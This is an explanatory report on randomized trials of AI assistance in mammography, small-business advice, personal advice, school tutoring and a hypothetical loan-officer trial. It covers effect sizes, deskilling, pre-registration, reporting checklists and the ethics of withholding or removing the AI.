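Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (the headline reverses the interval-cancer result) that the researchers plan to run the AI on the examinations that radiologists read without it. They can then check whether seeing a low score makes radiologists miss cancers or only saves them false alarms. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists believe the AI is safe, and testing that would require a comparison group of radiologists who don't use it.

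### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 322 of 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive an assistant based on GPT-4, which answered questions over WhatsApp with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received links to business guides, which they seem to have ignored. Offering something to both groups still made sense, because owners reported their own revenue and profit, and people who have received help may exaggerate their success to please the researchers.

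Over about two months, the assistant changed business performance by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But it lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or nearly 10% of revenue or profit, for owners whose businesses started below the median. It raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, for owners above the median, although the interval for that gain just includes zero.

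The difference between the two groups, 0.27, is more than five times the average effect, so 640 people were enough to detect it. Otis and colleagues registered this comparison in advance, along with comparisons by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT. In their appendix, the difference is still significant after a correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.03).

The 2024 version of the paper proposed that AI assistance affected weaker and stronger business owners differently because weaker owners asked about harder problems. The later version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that the gap came from which suggestions owners acted on, not from their questions or the answers they received. For example, an owner might choose between cutting prices and renting out new gaming accessories. The later explanation is plausible, but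 random assignment supports it less directly than it supports the effect itself, because owners chose which suggestions to follow.

If it is right, the owners still needed good judgment to benefit from the AI. The same might be true of a bank's loan officers if their tool offered several ways to structure a loan instead of a single recommendation. The average effect across officers could then hide serious harm to the weaker ones.

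Profit is an attractive measure of decision quality because it reflects what owners did in their businesses and doesn't depend on persuading a panel. It is also noisy. Among owners without the assistant, weekly profit averaged about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, with a standard deviation of about 8,700. The trial never withdrew the assistant, so it can't show whether owners became better or worse at running a business without it. After a few more months, the weaker owners might have learned to reject bad suggestions, or they might have run out of money.

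Ninety-seven percent of the owners completed every survey, partly because Otis and colleagues admitted only people who had already completed three. The bank could similarly require officers to take a few monthly tests before it randomizes anyone, but its results would then apply only to officers willing to take tests.

### Personal advice in Britain

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

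By then, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice reported following it. The figure was still above 60% for high-stakes advice. But these percentages don't measure the chatbot's influence, because someone it told to go to bed earlier may already have planned to. A better test would randomize the chatbot's recommendations, as in Anthropic's trial with analysts.

Part of the trial randomized whether the chatbot could see people's answers to earlier questionnaires. When it could, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it couldn't. Access to this information also slightly improved well-being at the follow-up. A chatbot with a year's information about its user might have more influence, but no one in this trial used it for that long.

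Discussing a problem with a chatbot left people feeling slightly worse than discussing hobbies with one. Two to three weeks later, the difference had shrunk to −0.02 on a combined well-being score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. This is good evidence that one conversation about a problem does little for well-being beyond what a chat about hobbies does. Both groups used a chatbot, so the result doesn't show how using one compares with having no AI.

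People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. But the gap was at least as large (0.17) among people who had only received suggestions about hobbies. Both gaps probably arose because motivated people tend both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of decision quality, because leaving a bad job may be the right decision and still make someone miserable for months. The trial can't show how people handle bad advice either, because Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies for ethical reasons.

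### AI tutors in schools

Two trials of AI tutors published in 2026 reported gains of very different sizes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics in Sierra Leone, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Researchers randomly assigned 48 classrooms in 12 schools to ordinary lessons or to eight weeks in which half the lessons used Gemini, Google's AI model. Teachers planned these lessons, and pupils worked in pairs. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and gave direct solutions in about 2% of its messages.

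The evidence is fairly good, since Google registered its analysis in advance and an outside firm scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But the estimate may be too high, because only an estimate above about 0.23 could have been statistically significant. Pupils in the same classroom resemble each other, so the standard error for the 1,423 who took both tests was 0.12, more than twice what it would have been for the same number of independent pupils. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49.

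Take-up was unusually high, with 69% of pupils in the Gemini classrooms reaching the planned 12 hours. Google estimates that reaching 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations, but this assumes that pupils who did less gained nothing. By its separate estimate of 0.016 per hour, 12 hours would raise scores by only about 0.19. Novelty may also have helped, because teachers described pupils rushing to class for the Gemini lessons.

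In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools where randomly assigned pupils practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor available. The pupils were low-performing (Chalkbeat), and the trial covered two school years (LA School Report). Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, often just to enter an answer.

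*One Click Away* puts the gain at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI, so the AI may have added nothing. In two trials of a reading tutor, described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the pupils who were meant to use it by themselves never did, even though their schools had set aside time.

AI can also set pupils back, as the unrestricted chatbot did in the Turkish schools. Differences in how pupils use a tool could explain a large gain, a small one and a loss. Suppose an hour of reasoning through problems with an AI adds 0.02 standard deviations, and an hour in which the AI does work the pupil would otherwise have done subtracts 0.03.

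| Invented setting | Hours of reasoning | Hours of replaced work | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons led by a teacher | 15 | 1 | +0.27 |
| An optional tutor that pupils rarely use | 4 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Homework done alone with a chatbot | 4 | 10 | −0.22 |

These numbers show only that such a mix could explain the results. The choice of outcome measure can also affect a trial's result. In Sierra Leone, half of the test's questions covered material from outside the trial period. A trial that used course grades instead could give a different result, because grades may depend on coursework done with the AI and on how strictly each teacher marks. A teacher who knows that her pupils have a tutor might also set harder assignments.

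The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In the Sierra Leone trial, the comparison classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the gain includes the effects of pair work and carefully planned lessons, which a school could introduce without AI.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* isolates the effect of AI better. It randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils to AI or non-AI support on the same practice platform and tested them a week later. During practice, the pupils with AI attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. That doesn't prove they understood more, since the two groups may have reached different questions.

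All of these trials measure learning, so they bear on the skilling effect and not on whether people make better decisions with AI.

### Which combinations are missing

The table covers the main studies in this report. "Nothing" means that the comparison relied on existing differences or changes over time.

| Study | Length of AI use | Unit of randomization | Main outcome | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
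| Fractions and reading | 10–15 minutes | People | Problems solved | At once |
| Programming with a new library | Up to 35 minutes | People | Quiz score | At once |
| Essays by US undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | People | Knowledge test | At once and a week later |
| School maths, Turkey | Several lessons | Classes | Exam score | Yes |
| Maths tutor, Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | Classes | Maths test | At the end |
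| Maths tutor, Tennessee | 2 school years | Groups of pupils | Maths achievement | Yes |
| Personal advice, UK | 20 minutes | People | Well-being | No |
| Business advice, Kenya | 2 months | People | Revenue and profit | No |
| Software development, METR | Months | Tasks | Time taken | Some tasks, by people who also use AI |
| Bail decisions, Wisconsin | About 2 years | Cases | Missed court dates and new crimes | Half the cases, same judge |
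| Mammography, Sweden | 20 months | Women screened | Interval cancers | Half the women, same radiologists |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | 3 months | Nothing | Adenomas found | On days without AI |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | Months | Nothing | Polyps found | After AI use ended |
| Secondary schools, China | Up to 30 months | Nothing | Exam marks | Monthly exams |
| Customer support | Months | Nothing | Problems solved per hour | During outages |

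None of these studies randomly assigns professionals to work with or without AI for months and then tests both groups without it. The school trials come closest in design, but their subjects are pupils who are still learning. The bail and mammography trials involve professionals who used AI for a long time, and they measure outcomes that matter, but the people who decided cases without AI also used it on other cases. The Kenyan trial randomized decision-makers for two months but never tested them without AI.

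The only test given a week or more after AI use followed a single session, so the trials don't show how much of any loss after months of use would persist. Also, no trial in the table randomly assigned some people to start late so that they could be compared with long-term users, which is the direct way to measure habituation.

Otis and colleagues could have filled several of these gaps in the last month of the Kenyan trial by switching the assistant off for a random half of its users and giving it to a random half of the other owners. That would have produced all four histories, with about 160 owners in each. If they had measured performance as precisely as in the main trial, each comparison would have had a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations, small enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.22. The average effect they found was too small to detect reliably this way, but a gain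 as large as the one among the stronger owners would have been about large enough.

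## Pre-registration and a worked trial protocol

A year-long trial produces so much data that analysts can calculate its result in many ways. Suppose the bank's trial with 60 officers is over, and the simplest analysis finds no effect at all. The analysts then reconsider five choices, each with two answers that someone could defend. These invented figures show how far each answer moves the estimate, in percentage points:

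| Choice | An answer that favours the AI | An answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Which month counts | Average the autumn months (+1.5) | Use December alone (−1.5) |
| Which AI version counts | Leave out the two weeks after an update (+1) | Count only the newest version (−1) |
| Which cases count | Leave out applications that a new rule settles (+1.5) | Leave out applications that nearly everyone gets right (−2) |
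| What counts as use | Leave out officers who rarely opened the AI (+1.5) | Count comparison officers with a chatbot as AI users (−1) |
| How to treat dropouts | Leave them out (+1) | Assume that AI users who left were doing badly (−1.5) |

If the shifts are additive, the answers that favour the AI give +6.5 points and the others give −7. Both would be significant in a trial of this size, so the same data can show that the AI helps or that it does harm.

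This can happen without dishonesty. An analyst who expects a benefit will probably look for mistakes when the estimate is zero and stop looking when it reaches +6. Five choices with two options each allow 32 analyses. If these were independent, there would be an 81% chance of at least one significant result even if the AI had no effect. They overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above the 5% for a single test. An experiment that lasts an afternoon offers fewer of these choices because it has one session, one version of the AI and few dropouts.

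### Registrations and analysis plans

A pre-registration is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses that researchers make before they know the results. Its value depends on how detailed it is. A bank that registers only "decision quality after a year of AI use" as its outcome can still run all 32 analyses and report the one it likes. A detailed plan would specify the month, the cases, how to handle dropouts and the statistical test, leaving one main analysis.

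Economists often register a trial without a pre-analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in leading economics journals. Researchers had registered the trial before it ended in only 83 of the articles, and only 44 of those had an analysis plan.

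Brodeur and colleagues examined results close to the 5% significance threshold. An excess just on the significant side suggests p-hacking (trying several analyses until one is significant) or publication bias (non-significant results going unpublished). Registration alone made no clear difference, but among registered trials, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with an analysis plan. By a separate estimate, significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely in registered trials without one.

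This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that plans work. The comparison was exploratory and found no difference at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan also didn't differ significantly from unregistered trials, which is odd if plans prevent p-hacking. Researchers who write plans may differ from those who don't, in ways that hide the benefit or create the appearance of one.

The better argument for a plan is that readers can check the published analysis against it. They often need to, because about a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) objects that public data and materials would let readers test any unreported hypothesis themselves. But that requires data researchers can share, and a bank can't publish its customers' loan files. The paper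 also points out that journals can reduce publication bias by deciding whether to accept a study before they see its results, with or without a pre-registration.

### A registered experiment on AI advice

Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger registered an experiment on whether helpful AI advice makes leaders more likely to follow bad advice later. The entry, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), is public on the American Economic Association's RCT Registry. Participants decide three business cases in one session. In the first two, only the treatment group gets AI advice, and the advice is good. In the third, everyone answers alone and then sees the same misleading recommendation to spend another $10 million launching a product that will probably lose money.

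The primary outcome is how far people move towards the AI's recommendation. The answers are scored A = 0 (the best choice), B = 1 and C = 2 (the AI's choice), so switching from A to C scores +2 and switching from C to B scores −1. The primary test compares these scores between the two groups with ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps.

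The test includes every eligible leader, even those who chose C before seeing the advice and so can't move towards it. By the third case, the treatment group has already had the AI's help twice, which may have changed its first answers. Dropping people because of those answers could remove different kinds of leaders from the two groups and undo the balance created by random assignment. Including leaders who can't move towards C does make the average effect smaller.

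Rønning submitted the entry on 23 June 2026, three days before the experiment began. The AEA RCT Registry keeps old versions and lists the changes, so readers can follow what happened next. On 15 August, the planned last day, only 94 eligible leaders had taken part, and Rønning extended the deadline to 1 September because recruitment was slow. A third version, from 6 November, records 102 eligible leaders, about half of the planned 200. The summary describes the same primary test in all three versions.

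Extending a study can bias it if the researcher first looks at the results and continues only when they disappoint. The entry rules out using interim results to decide whether to keep recruiting. A register can't prove that nobody looked, but it shows readers that the test stayed the same when the end date changed. The entry also states that there was no formal power calculation and that a null result will not be treated as proof of no effect. With 53 leaders in one group and 49 in the other, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, compared with 0.4 for the planned sample.

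### What protocols and reports should state

Medical researchers have two checklists for trials of AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which they write before the trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they publish afterwards. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out the 15 items of SPIRIT-AI. A protocol must state the AI's version, where its input data come from and what happens when they are poor or missing. It must also describe the AI's output, the expertise its users need and how the output will contribute to decisions. It must include any plans to analyse the AI's errors and state whether others can access the system.

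Under CONSORT-AI, the final report should give much the same information, including whether the version changed during the trial. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 medical trials and found that only 20% met the item on the AI's version. Only 31% met the item on access to the full protocol, which readers need to check whether the analysis changed.

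Both AI checklists extend general ones that have since been updated. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds items on where readers can find the analysis plan, who is in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data. Reports must also give reasons for important changes, including any outcomes or analyses that weren't in the plan. The statement recommends using the existing AI checklist until it is aligned with the new version.

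These lists make a trial easier to judge, but a trial can meet every item and still be badly designed. They also have gaps for long-run studies. Neither AI checklist has an item on how long each decision-maker has already used the AI, and CONSORT-AI deliberately omits guidance on systems that keep learning during a trial.

### When the AI changes during the trial

A supplier may withdraw the AI version named in the protocol before the year is over. Brodeur and colleagues accept that researchers can't always follow a plan strictly in a long trial, and suggest that they clearly identify any departures.

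Suppose the supplier announces in August that it will replace the model on 1 September. Before the switch, the bank should publish a dated amendment giving both version numbers, the reason for the change and the names of anyone who has seen results. Someone who hasn't seen results should write the amendment. The bank should also save the AI's outputs, as Trattner advises, and run both versions on the same archived files. If the old version gets 75% of these files right and the new one 79%, readers will know that the tool itself improved by 4 percentage points on them.

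December should remain the primary month, and the bank should report the original analysis next to any new one. If the bank decides in January that November was more representative, it can report November too, but as an exploratory result. Even with a good reason for the change, the bank will have chosen November after seeing the December results.

Neither a pre-registered plan nor an amendment can fix a poor outcome measure, such as how often people agree with the AI. Nor can a plan make up for missing participants, such as the developers who refused to join METR's second experiment or the 98 leaders missing from Rønning's study. Registration may even make a weak study look stronger, because readers tend to trust registered trials more.

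### A protocol for the loan trial

Sixty officers are too few to detect a 4-point effect, so this protocol covers nine banks with 60 officers each, or 540 officers in 108 branches. Every officer takes a baseline test in December, before the AI is introduced in January.

| Item | Rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How does a year with the AI change officers' accuracy with it, and does it lower their accuracy without it? | Managers need both answers before they buy. | Two main questions give two chances of a false finding. |
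| Arms | 270 officers have the AI from January until their final test, and 270 get it only afterwards. Everyone counts in the assigned group, whether or not they use it. | Two large groups give the most precise comparison. | Nobody starts late or stops early in real work, so the trial can't track habituation month by month. |
| Randomization | A computer picks two or three of the five officers in each branch. It also distributes applications among officers at random. | Randomizing whole branches would take far more officers. | Colleagues may share what they learn from the AI. |
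| AI version | All users get updates on the same day in April, July and October, then none until the tests end. | This is close to what a bank would buy. | The result covers a mixture of versions. |
| Primary month | December, the twelfth month | The novelty has probably worn off by then. | A slower loss of skill may appear only in the second year. |
| Blinded audit | A panel working without AI judges 40 of each officer's December applications. It sees neither the decision nor the AI's recommendation, and doesn't know who had the AI. | A panel can also judge refused applications. | At ten minutes a file, the audit takes 3,600 hours, and the panel may share the officers' biases. |
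| Withdrawal test | Between January and March, each officer takes a two-week holiday and then judges 100 archived files alone. None of them appeared in the baseline test. | The break gives frustration time to fade and is the same for both groups. | Each test takes about two days, and everyone has to take a winter holiday. |
| Sample size | 540 officers, of whom 450 must finish | 450 are enough to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, if there is none. | Nine banks have to agree on one AI and one set of files. |
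| Equivalence margin | The banks report "no important loss" only if the whole 90% interval for the skilling effect lies above −2 points. | A 2-point loss means 20 more mistakes a year for an officer working alone. | The trial can't rule out smaller losses. |
| Dropouts | The banks pay people who leave to return for the test. Analysts estimate any missing scores from baseline scores, then repeat the analysis with worse scores for missing AI users. | The officers who leave may be those who lost the most skill. | The answer partly depends on assumptions that nobody can check. |
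| Stopping | In June, an independent monitor sees an audit of 20 decisions per officer. The trial stops early only if AI users are at least 3.3 points less accurate. | Applicants shouldn't bear a clear harm for a whole year. | The panel has 10,800 more files to judge, and a clear benefit in June won't end the trial. |

The sample size calculation assumes, as before, that the intraclass correlation is 0.05 and that the baseline test explains half of the lasting differences between officers. If 450 officers finish, the December audit can reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points between the groups. Auditing all of each officer's roughly 80 December decisions would double the panel's work and lower the detectable difference only to 2.3 points. The withdrawal test is harder to shorten, because with 40 files in each test instead of 100, the trial would need about 700 officers to finish.

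Even this large trial could easily be inconclusive about skill. It has an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss if the true loss is zero, but only about a one-in-three chance if the true loss is 1 point. Dropouts could also overturn a reassuring result. If the estimate is zero, the 90% interval extends down to −1.3 points. But if a sixth of the AI users are missing and would have scored 4 points lower than the analysts assumed, the interval reaches −2 and the analysts can't report "no important loss".

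The June rule is strict because the monitor shouldn't end the trial over a chance result. If the AI has no effect, AI users have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking 3.3 points worse in that audit.

The banks could also estimate habituation without a third arm. After the withdrawal test, each officer would judge 40 more archived files with the AI switched on. This would be the comparison officers' first use of it, so the gap between the groups would estimate habituation. This estimate should be a secondary result, because archived files aren't real work and the long-term users will have just gone at least two weeks without the tool.

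### Withholding and removing the AI

Half of the officers in this trial go more than a year without a tool that may help them, and much of any resulting harm falls on applicants. If the AI prevents four mistakes in every hundred decisions, the 270 comparison officers will make about 10,800 avoidable mistakes in the first year. If it causes mistakes instead, it will harm applicants whose officers have it. The trial is defensible because nobody knows in January whether the AI will prevent mistakes or cause them. A hospital would find it harder to justify withholding an AI for a year if earlier trials had shown that it saved lives.

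Giving the AI to everyone at once would avoid this unequal treatment but leave no comparison group. The banks might then never find out that their officers were losing skill, and future applicants would get worse decisions.

Applicants don't choose to take part, so the banks owe them some protection. The audit will show that officers wrongly refused some people, and the banks should reconsider those applications. This won't affect the trial, because the officers' original decisions are already on record.

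Officers may find it hard to refuse a study run by their employer. An outside group should hold the test scores, and managers should never see an individual's results or use them in decisions about pay or dismissal. Otherwise, officers who fear they have lost skill have good reason to avoid the withdrawal test, and their absence would bias the result.

Taking the AI away can do more harm than never providing it, because officers may have lost skill while using it. The protocol therefore tests officers without the AI only on archived files, where a mistake can't deprive anyone of a loan. Hospitals could similarly use old scans or recorded examinations. However, people may take less care when nothing is at stake.

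Some experiments also give people wrong advice on purpose. Rønning used fictional cases and told participants afterwards that some of the advice had been misleading. A bank that plants wrong recommendations in archived files should tell its officers soon after the test, before they can apply a false lesson to a real applicant. Trattner likewise advises against delaying a necessary correction just to avoid affecting a later measurement.

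Once the tests are over, the banks should give the comparison officers the AI, with proper training, unless the trial has shown that it does harm. If long-term users have lost skill, the banks should also pay for regular practice without the AI, because the loss came from using a tool their employer gave them.
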